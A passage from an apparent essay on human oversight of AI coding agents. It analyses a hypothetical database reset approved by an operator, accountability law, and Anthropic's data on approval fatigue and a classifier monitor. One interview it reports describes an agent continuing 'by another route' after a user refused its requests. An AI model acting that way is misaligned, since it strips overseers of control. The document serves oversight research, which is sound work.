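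Redundancy may matter more to the ticket company. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines an overlap coefficient, the share of an AI's cues that the human already knows. A value close to 1 means the AI adds little new information. For someone who approves an agent's commands, it is more useful to know what share of their own cues came from the agent. On the day of the database reset, nearly all of Ana's did, so her approval gave the company little protection as a second opinion.

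### Transfer entropy and the "parasite" study

Mutual information has no direction, since X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy to measure how much one process helps to predict the next step of another, beyond what the other's own past predicts. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives the simplest version, which looks back only one step:

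T(Y→X) = I(X′;Y|X)

This is the environment's share in the system-first division. In the toy case, the transfer entropy from the operator to the plan is 0.194 bits.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on the heart rate and breathing rate of a sleeping patient with sleep apnea. Time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy indicated a stronger flow from heart to breath. He cautioned that both rates could be responding to a common external trigger.

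James and colleagues object to calling transfer entropy a flow because it adds unique and synergistic information together, and they would count only the unique part. By their standard, no information flows from the operator in the toy case, although she changes 3 percent of the results. Transfer entropy can also miss an influence entirely. In one of their examples, two random series jointly determine a third, yet the transfer entropy from either one to the third is zero. An analyst who compared the log of outcomes separately with Ana's answers and with the agent's proposals could miss an effect that appears only when the two are combined.

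*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) uses entropy, mutual information and transfer entropy to study whether a person and a generative AI system can merge into one individual in Krakauer's sense. It describes a vicious cycle in which someone finds it easier to ask the machine than to look at the world, gets worse at looking, and then asks the machine more often.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold simulated a user, a machine and an environment, with no real people or actual chatbot involved. Each had two possible states. The user either knew the task well or didn't, the machine had a stronger or a weaker model, and the environment was complex or simple. They calculated the probability of each next state from formulas whose weights they chose. The simulated user learned by trial and error which prompts worked, and the results were averaged over 50 runs.

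When the machine strongly influenced the user and changed slowly, the mutual information between them stayed high. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as a sign that the two operated as a unit. In the "parasite" run, they set the machine to influence the user very weakly and depend strongly on its own past. The machine became more predictable while the user did not, and transfer entropy was much higher from user to machine than from machine to user.

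That asymmetry largely follows from the chosen weights. The run shows that transfer entropy can detect a one-sided relationship, not that people have one with chatbots. Hu-Bolz and Stovold acknowledge that they have not calibrated the model with real-world data, and they plan user studies to do so. "Parasite" also implies harm, which transfer entropy does not measure. A thermometer in a lake depends heavily on the lake and hardly affects it, but it is not a parasite. Mutual information is also weaker evidence of merging than Krakauer's test, which concerns how well the pair's present state predicts its next one. Two clocks set to the same time have high mutual information even if they are in different countries.

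### Sources of error

**Variables and time steps.** Riedl and Rosas note that the theory doesn't specify the parts, the target, the timescale or the measure of redundancy. In the toy case, the plan is a single bit, so the operator's 0.194 bits are about a fifth of the total. If the analyst recorded the full text of each command instead, the plan might contain hundreds of bits and the operator's share would almost disappear, even though her job would be the same. The time step has a similar effect. If Ana answers twenty prompts an hour and the analyst records the system every second, at least 3,580 of the 3,600 records contain no answer from her.

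Krakauer and colleagues warn that the regularities they look for are unlikely to appear over very short or very long periods. A boundary can also move during the period of study. In *Community First Theory*'s measurements of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena*, 97 percent of cells were strongly coupled to their siblings soon after dividing. In the middle phase, 27 percent were informationally closed, and some of the coupling returned before the next division. Similarly, if Ana reads carefully in her first week and automatically in her tenth, an average over both weeks would not describe how she reads in either.

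These estimates are unreliable when events are rare and observations are few. If Ana refuses 3 percent of commands at random, there is a 72 percent chance that eleven consecutive resets will include no refusal. An analyst who saw only those eleven would estimate her contribution at zero. Even in a hundred prompts, the analyst could easily see one refusal or six, and would then estimate 0.08 or 0.33 bits instead of 0.194.

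Small samples can also create synergy that isn't there. Van Santen and colleagues give the size of the error for three variables with L possible values each and N observations. The usual estimate of redundancy minus synergy is too low by about

(L − 1)³ / (2N ln 2) bits

With ten values per variable and a thousand observations, the error is 0.53 bits, more than twice the operator's contribution in the toy case.

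An analyst can mistake correlation for influence. Suppose an alarm about a failing server reaches both Ana and the agent. She refuses the next command, and the agent changes its plan. In the log, her refusal predicts the change of plan, but the alarm caused both. The analyst can also condition on the alarm, as Schreiber proposes for a known common cause, but only if somebody recorded it. James and Crutchfield (2016), in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, conclude that most of Shannon's measures are inadequate for discovering causal relations. Van Santen and colleagues hold that claims about mechanisms need assumptions from outside the data, including that there are no hidden common causes and no selection. Ana's log violates the assumption of no selection if it omits commands that the harness allowed without asking her.

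An experiment can avoid some of these problems. In *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025) object that ordinary mutual information depends on which states occurred and on where the process started. They instead calculate what would happen if someone set the system and the environment to every combination of states equally often. They define synergy as the joint information minus what the system and the environment each carry alone. In the toy case, the synergy is 1 bit no matter how rarely the operator flips the plan, and it would be 0 if her button were disconnected. An ordinary log can't be used to tell a disconnected button from a working one that the operator never uses.

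The ticket company could run this experiment on a copy of its software, with a script that answers the prompts at random. The result would show whether the answers control which commands run. The company would still have to test Ana to learn how well she judges them.

The volume of information exchanged can be mistaken for its importance. *Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) measures exchanges between people and agents in bits per hour. On this account, every task requires a certain total amount of information from planning, interruptions and review, so whatever planning leaves out has to arrive later. At the ticket company, Ben's file is part of planning, and the prompts Ana answers are interruptions. The file lacked the new server address, so Ana would have had to supply it, and a prompt that invites a quick "yes" is a poor way to get it from her. Loosmore counts only "useful" bits but leaves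 open how to decide which bits are useful.

Shannon's measures do not capture that distinction. If Ana approves 97 percent of commands, each approval carries only 0.044 bits because it is expected. The approval that erased four hours of ticket orders carried no more information than one for a harmless reset. To reflect the difference, the company would have to weight each answer by what depends on it, such as the number of orders at risk. Information theory does not supply those weights.

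## Finding who answers for the result

After the database reset, ticket buyers want their money back, managers want to know whose fault it was, and somebody has to explain how a command meant for a test copy reached the live database. Different parties may have to meet these demands. The company may owe refunds even if no employee did anything wrong, and Ana may deserve some blame without owing anyone money. The person best able to explain the model's behaviour may be an engineer at the AI developer who had never heard of the ticket company. The accountability criterion draws the boundary by who must answer for the result, so an analyst who uses it must first decide whether "answer" means paying, taking the blame or explaining.

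### Liability, blame and explanation

In each case, the analyst can collect the same four facts about everyone involved:

1. Duty: what a law, a contract or a job description required of them before the accident.
2. Authority: what they could refuse, stop or change without asking anyone.
3. Knowledge: what they knew, or could have found out in time.
4. A real chance to act: whether they had the time, the attention and a working means of intervening.

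Legal liability depends heavily on duty. In many legal systems, an employer must compensate outsiders for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the managers didn't know what the employee was doing. Blame normally requires all four, because it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor stop. Someone can owe an explanation without having had any power over the event, but they need access to the records to give a good one.

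The conditions for blame resemble the conditions for overseeing a machine well. Sterz and colleagues, as summarised in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), hold that an effective overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk), self-control and fitting intentions. An exhausted overseer lacks self-control in this sense, and one who doesn't care about the job lacks fitting intentions.

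Faas and colleagues also ran workshops that illustrate how little the formal power to correct an AI system may help in practice. Participants had 20 minutes to check the system's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. They knew the subject and had a sample solution, but those who tried to check every answer found this ineffective and frustrating.

For the database reset, the facts look like this:

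| | Ana | Ben | The company's managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Approve or refuse risky commands | Keep the instruction file correct | Organise the work and pass on news of the server move |
| Authority | Refuse any single command | Edit the file at any time | Change the prompts, the staffing and the permissions |
| Knowledge | Saw the address, but seems not to have known it was live | Knew the file, and could have checked it against the new servers | Knew that the servers had moved |
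| Real chance to act | A few seconds, after eleven harmless resets | Two weeks | Two weeks, and longer for the design of the prompts |

The company is the obvious party to compensate the buyers, since it sold them the tickets. Ben seems to deserve more blame than Ana, though less if nobody told him about the move. Ana and Ben can each explain their own part, but only the AI developer might be able to explain why the model tried a reset instead of some other repair.

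The boundary therefore depends on what the analyst wants to know. For liability, it includes the company as a legal body, along with Ana and Ben because they work there. For blame, it includes only the individuals who meet all four conditions, and Ana may not be one of them. For explanation, it can extend to the AI developer.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act assigns many of these duties in advance. It defines an AI system as "machine-based", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, so Ana can't be part of one. The Act gives duties to the AI developer as a provider and to the ticket company as a deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act's term "operator" includes deployers, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, so here it covers Ana's employer, not Ana.

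The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants. The oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it safely. The Act thus treats overseers as outside the AI system, even though it treats controls they use, such as a stop button, as part of it.

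This holds even where the deployer may not act without human confirmation. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer may act on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. These people are gates in Baum and Laux's sense, yet the Act's definition leaves them outside the AI system.

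The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act covers, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A company that assigns oversight to an untrained employee has itself broken the rule, regardless of what the employee later does.

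As of December 2026, however, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. Legislators postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems connected with products under the safety laws in Annex I. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

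The amended Article 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), already applies. It requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of people who operate AI systems for them, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The ticket company could comply in part by teaching Ana that the model writes the descriptions on her prompts. The company would probably have no duty under Articles 14 and 26 even in 2028, because repairing booking software is not one of the high-risk uses. Those two articles are useful to it mainly as a model of how to assign oversight.

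### Whether a person took part in the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Baum and Laux distinguish this rule from the oversight rule in Article 14 of the AI Act, though lawyers often treat the two as much the same. On the usual reading, Article 22 calls for a person who is necessary to the decision, while Article 14 calls for one who can correct a process that runs without them.

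The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the proceedings as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the details and their weighting secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

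The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The judges concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. Although the bank still had to act before anyone was refused a loan, the Court found an earlier decision in the scoring, without first asking how carefully anyone at the bank had looked at the application.

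One of the court's reasons was that OQ could not otherwise get a proper explanation. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the logic behind the score. The bank might have that duty, but it generally wouldn't have the information. The court therefore interpreted "decision" in a way that put the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which could fulfil it.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling led to the decision. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

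The same section sets an easier standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Suppose the ticket company uses a model to cancel the accounts of suspected ticket touts, and gives Ana thirty seconds to object to each cancellation. Under the intelligence services' standard, the cancellations would not count as entirely automated, even if she ignored every one. Under the general test, the company would have to show that her part in them was meaningful.

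From 31 March to 29 May, the UK's data protection regulator consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions (ICO, 2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that, under the draft, a token check is not enough. The person needs real authority, an understanding of the basis for the machine's output, and the ability to challenge or override it. These requirements nearly match the four facts in the table, but they don't cover whether the person has enough time, and someone with authority and understanding may still have 600 cases to get through before five o'clock.

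Companies have an incentive to exaggerate how much humans are involved, because meaningful involvement frees them from the special safeguards. They may also misjudge it. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that the regulator found many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions somewhere in the process.

The EU may also change its own test. The European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating separate amendments to the GDPR when the AI amendments took effect in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

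The European and British tests establish whether a human took part in a particular decision about a particular customer, not whether Ana belongs to the system that cancels accounts. If she investigates one account and passes the next without investigating it, the answer can differ between two customers on the same morning.

### Moral crumple zones

A person can meet a formal test of involvement and still have had very little control. The anthropologist M. C. Elish describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the source of the term Kroll and colleagues use. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by leaving the nearest human operator with the blame.

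One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. After a fault stopped the normal flow of water, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then failed to close. A control-room light that had come on when the valve opened went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether the controls were sending the valve a signal to open, and no instrument showed the valve's actual position.

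Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show that the system contained too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and much of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission later concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also faulted their training, the written procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Elish objects that "human error" became the short version of this story, although the operators had acted on the information they had in a badly designed control room.

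Ana's prompt had a similar defect. "Reset the test database" described the model's intended action, just as the light showed the command sent to the valve, but neither showed what was actually happening. Ana was somewhat better placed than the operators, because the address was at least on her screen.

An analyst can look for a moral crumple zone by comparing the blame each person receives with their authority, knowledge and real chance to act. Ana would be in one if the ticket company disciplined her and left the prompt unchanged. The famous accidents Elish discusses can't show how common the pattern is, because they are famous partly for the disputes over who was at fault.

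### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, wanted to know what people need in order to have real control over a machine that acts by itself. They were responding to the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many participants demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) sets two conditions:

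- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The database reset fails the tracking condition. The company had a good reason not to empty the live database, but the command ran anyway because neither the model nor Ana responded to the fact that the address now belonged to a different server. If the harness had checked the server's identity and refused to run the command, the arrangement would have tracked the company's reason in this case without a human operator. The tracking condition therefore gives no reason to include Ana in the system, since an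 operator who approves prompts without reading them does nothing to help meet it.

Tracing is harder to apply at the ticket company. Ana knows that her colleagues will hold her responsible for what she approves, but she doesn't understand the servers well enough to foresee what a command will do. Ben understands the agent much better, though he may think he is responsible for its code and not for the commands it runs. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, so the company can't meet this requirement by combining Ana's awareness of responsibility with Ben's technical knowledge.

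An outcome can trace back to someone who is not part of the deployed system, such as a designer who left last year. The function rule of Kroes and colleagues places that designer outside the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven provide a way to find people who can fairly answer for a machine, but a separate argument is needed to show that those people are part of the system.

### Regulating the human and the machine together

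In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that regulators should treat the human and the machine as one system. They focus on people who take part in particular decisions made with an algorithm's help. Policymakers like to add such people because humans and machines seem to have complementary strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A badly designed combination can have the weaknesses of both, such as a machine that makes strange mistakes and a person too bored to notice them.

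Crootof and colleagues' remedy starts with deciding what the human is for. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, making a decision more legitimate, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, slowing the process down, and being someone to hold liable. Other roles include keeping a person in a job and helping users deal with the machine. Regulators can then require whatever the chosen role needs, such as time, training or a different interface. The proposal draws on lessons from railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where regulators have long had to deal with people and equipment together.

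Naming the role makes it easier to see when an arrangement fails. If Ana is there to correct errors, it is a warning sign when she gives eleven approvals in a row without looking at the address. If she is there to slow the agent down, a prompt she can dismiss with one key is the wrong design. But if the company mainly wants a name in the log, she fully performs her role on the day of the reset, and the company has deliberately built a moral crumple zone.

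This approach is hard to put into practice because a regulator can test a machine before anyone buys it, but can't test it with operators whom future customers haven't hired yet. The AI Act deals with this by making the provider responsible for the design and the deployer responsible for the operators. But both may do their duty without anyone testing the machine and its operators together.

### Whether accountability can draw a boundary

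All of this could be criticized as circular. If the company argues that Ana must answer for the reset because she was part of the system that caused it, it can't then use her accountability to prove that she was part of the system. On this view, an analyst has to decide who is part of the system by some other test before working out who is accountable.

The reply is that organisations and legislators assign duties to roles before anything goes wrong. On the Monday before the reset, Ana's job description already required her to approve or refuse risky commands. She would have had that duty even if the database had survived, and an analyst can look it up without a theory of the system's boundary. The analyst can therefore start from recorded duties and draw the boundary around the people who hold them.

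This avoids the circular reasoning only if the duties don't already assume a boundary, and some do. The AI Act requires deployers to appoint people to oversee a system it defines as a machine, so using that duty to show that overseers are outside the system would only repeat the definition. The judges in OQ's case drew the limits of a "decision" partly by asking who could explain it, but they avoided this problem because they argued from the GDPR's purpose of protecting people and did not assume that SCHUFA was a decision-maker.

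The accountability criterion also works better if it counts only duties to do something while the system is running. Ana has such a duty. If the ticket company has insured itself against lost orders, the insurer took on a duty long before the accident and may well have to pay, but nobody would call it part of the coding agent's operation, and this restriction excludes it. The restriction makes the criterion depend on a statement of what the system does, much as the function rule does.

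Managers may write job descriptions to suit themselves. A manager could make Ana "responsible for all commands" without telling her about the servers, and the system boundary would then include her mainly as someone to blame. Wherever the boundary lies, a reviewer can detect this by checking whether she has the authority, knowledge and opportunity to act. If she doesn't, her duty is still on record, but it is poor evidence that the system has a working safeguard.

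### Duties across an organisation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to record such duties before an accident. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar of psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an employee who happens to notice mistakes is not an overseer. Somebody has to assign the role explicitly, train the people who fill it and give them a place in the organisation.

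The framework has a task layer, which contains the work, the AI system, any people who do the work with it, and the rules they follow. Around it is an oversight layer, in which people monitor the task and intervene. Gaube and colleagues usually divide oversight further:

| Kind of oversight | What the overseer does | At the ticket company |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Stops or changes single outputs before they do harm | Ana, at the prompt |
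| Systemic | Looks for patterns and changes the AI system, the task or the organisation | Ben, when he corrects the instruction file |
| Compliance | Enforces laws and contracts | Nobody, so far |

Such a table lists roles, and one person can have several. In the framework's medical example, a radiologist uses an AI tool to read scans, overrides its mistakes and reports recurring ones to the people who maintain it. Like Ana, the radiologist both takes part in the task and oversees it. An analyst who draws the boundary around the task layer has to include the radiologist as a participant but exclude them as an overseer.

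For each role, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer can get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether the overseer can intervene in a way that is feasible at the time. Ability to intervene includes formal authority, skill, willingness and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility includes the burden of intervening, so Ana may be formally allowed to refuse but find it very hard to do so when refusing would hold up a Friday ticket release for an hour.

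Spreading responsibility over several people can also weaken it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found two formally appointed overseers and a risk that each would leave a problem to the other. They also tried it on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises show that filling in the template can reveal unclear duties, but not that organisations which fill it in have fewer accidents.

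The template would probably have exposed a missing connection at the ticket company. Gaube and colleagues expect overseers to pass information and warnings between layers, for example from an operator to a developer. Ana had no agreed way to ask Ben whether an address was current, and nobody had the job of telling either of them when a server moved.

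## Operators who approve an agent's actions

Ana's long run of approvals is ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic published this figure in August 2026, when it announced that a second model would do the approver's job by default on several of its plans. It also compared people with that model on the same dangerous commands. An analyst can therefore apply the boundary tests to measured behaviour in Claude Code as well as to an invented employee.

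### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how, in March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and Anthropic's engineers wrote of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the company put the figure at 97 percent and took it as a sign that many users click reflexively.

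The approval rate alone can't show this. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of commands, which is more than actual users approve. The settings people choose are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62 percent of users had either bypassed permission checks or told the harness not to ask again about some shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

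Tiredness is only one possible reason for repeated approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may also come from habit or pressure to deliver, so a tool that treats it as a sign of growing trust may be wrong. One interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still within the limit those refusals had set.

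The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

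Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, thirteen times the rate for single commands. One partial explanation, from *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is that abstract plans and previews of file changes give the reader the most information, and a raw one-line command gives the least. But the two rates don't measure the same thing, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different one, even when the user sees no danger in the original.

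### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage. The classifier model that reviews actions in auto mode judged the same commands.

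| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports that the testers stopped 143 dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 937. The classifier stopped 800 that the testers did not, and the testers stopped 6 that the classifier did not. The other figures here follow by arithmetic. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. If either could have vetoed a command, they would have stopped 943 between them. The testers caught about 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. Six cases are few, but they suggest that the commands the classifier missed were hard for people to catch too.

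The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt, so some of the drop may come from differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

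A larger gap in the comparison is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The nearest figures come from the company's tests in March, when the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones by employees. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted. There are no equivalent figures for the testers, who also had none of their own data at risk. Ana might read more carefully when real ticket orders are at stake.

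Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Approval prompts interrupt its customers, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more proposed code changes. It also published the comparison in the announcement that defended the new default. But its evidence from ordinary use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

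The programmer Simon Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for confirmation. He also points to the 11 percent of commands that the classifier let through, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

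### The information in an approval

The approval rate and the test result together show how far a person can be necessary for an outcome without helping to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The following calculation is only an illustration. It combines 97 percent, which comes from everyday use, with 13.6 percent, which comes from a test, and it assumes that 1 percent of commands are dangerous. For 10,000 commands, rounded to whole numbers, this gives:

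| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| Harmless | 286 | 9,614 | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Let A be the operator's answer and D whether the command is dangerous. With 3 percent refusals, the answer has an entropy of 0.194 bits, and with 1 percent danger, D has an entropy of 0.081 bits. The mutual information between them is

I(A;D) = H(A) − H(A|D) = 0.1944 − 0.1928 ≈ 0.0016 bits

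which is about 2 percent of the uncertainty about danger. A colleague who learns that the operator approved a command should lower the chance that it is dangerous from 1 percent to 0.89 percent. After a refusal, the chance rises to 4.5 percent, so the command is still probably harmless.

None of the 10,000 commands can run without the operator's approval, so by Baum and Laux's definition the approval is a gate every time. Under the information-flow criterion, the result for the same log depends on which variable is of interest. The operator's answer gives all 0.194 bits of information about whether a command runs, but almost none about whether it should run.

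The result depends much more on the 13.6 percent blocking rate than on the assumed share of dangerous commands. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, the operator's answers would still remove little more than 1 percent of the uncertainty. But an operator who stopped half of the dangerous commands would supply 0.016 bits of information, ten times as much, while still approving 97 percent of all commands. A company therefore can't tell from the approval rate alone whether its approvers are any good. At the 5 percent blocking rate late in a session, the operator supplies less than 0.0001 bits, if the overall refusal rate stays at 3 percent.

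The classifier does far better under the same assumptions. With the August catch rate of 89 percent and the March false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, its verdicts provide about 0.057 bits of information about danger, removing 70 percent of the uncertainty. The missing rates matter because a true false-alarm rate of 5 percent would reduce the information provided to about 0.033 bits.

The calculation treats the 286 refusals of harmless commands as noise, but a user may refuse a safe command because it is slow or solves the wrong problem. The user's answers might contain a good deal of information about what the user wants, which the calculation doesn't measure.

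### From approving to interrupting

Many experienced users had stopped approving each command before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 percent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does from a user's message until it next stops.

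In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users move from gate to switch. Anthropic interprets their increased interruptions as a sign of active monitoring and concludes that they aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence that the user was checking for safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 percent. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, so the averages don't prove that any one person changed.

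A switch also has to work in time. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but not a command that empties a database in a second.

Cognitive systems engineering, the field Hollnagel and Woods helped to found, already held that automation gives people a different kind of work and doesn't simply reduce it. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) applies this idea to a study of Anthropic's own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they built tools to show them what the agents were doing. Such an employee can still be part of a joint cognitive system, but answering twenty prompts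 an hour would use up their limited attention on commands that are nearly all harmless.

### A classifier in the operator's place

From 14 August 2026, auto mode was the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions extended this default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Sessions at some organisations that handle health data still start in Manual mode.

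The change is close to an experiment on the boundary, because the agent and the task can stay the same while one setting determines whether a person has to consent. The table below applies each family of tests to the two modes. The first row assumes that the function is to deliver working software. All the results are extrapolations, since the tests' inventors did not discuss Claude Code's modes.

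| Test | Person in Manual mode | Same person in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| The function needs the person, and someone can redesign the job | Inside | Outside for routine commands, inside where a rule requires consent |
| The task's information passes through the person | Inside, at a narrow step | Inside for requests, absent from most commands |
| The joint system needs the person to stay in control | Inside, but contributes little if the test figures hold | Inside if the person watches and steps in |
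| The agent cannot change the person at will | Environment | Environment |
| The person would adapt if actions had different effects | An agent, with membership undecided | The same |
| The person directs a process and gets feedback from it | Inside, controlling single commands | Inside, controlling settings and whole sessions |
| A command cannot run without the person | Inside | Outside, with a switch |
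| The person's answers distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones | Barely | Usually no answer to measure |
| The person has a duty while the system runs | Inside, if the job includes approval | Inside, if the job includes supervision |
| The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system | Outside | Outside |

The setting changes the results of tests based on whether the person is necessary, but not those based on whether the person has authority. The information test differs from both because it detects little contribution from the person even in Manual mode. That doesn't put the person outside the system. A smoke alarm with a dead battery is still part of a building's fire protection, and an inspector who left it off the list would miss the fault. A sensible safety test of Manual mode would include the person and record how rarely they stop anything. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers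 did this by counting what got past a person at a prompt.

Some evidence suggests that operators also adapt. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) collects accounts from three customers for Anthropic's website. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most work, but when a session touches production infrastructure, he changes mode and verifies each step by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reviews every comment himself before the agent posts it on a colleague's code. Both engineers change their behaviour when an action would have different consequences, as Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, so their accounts show what careful users can do but are not evidence of what most users do.

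### What stays with the user

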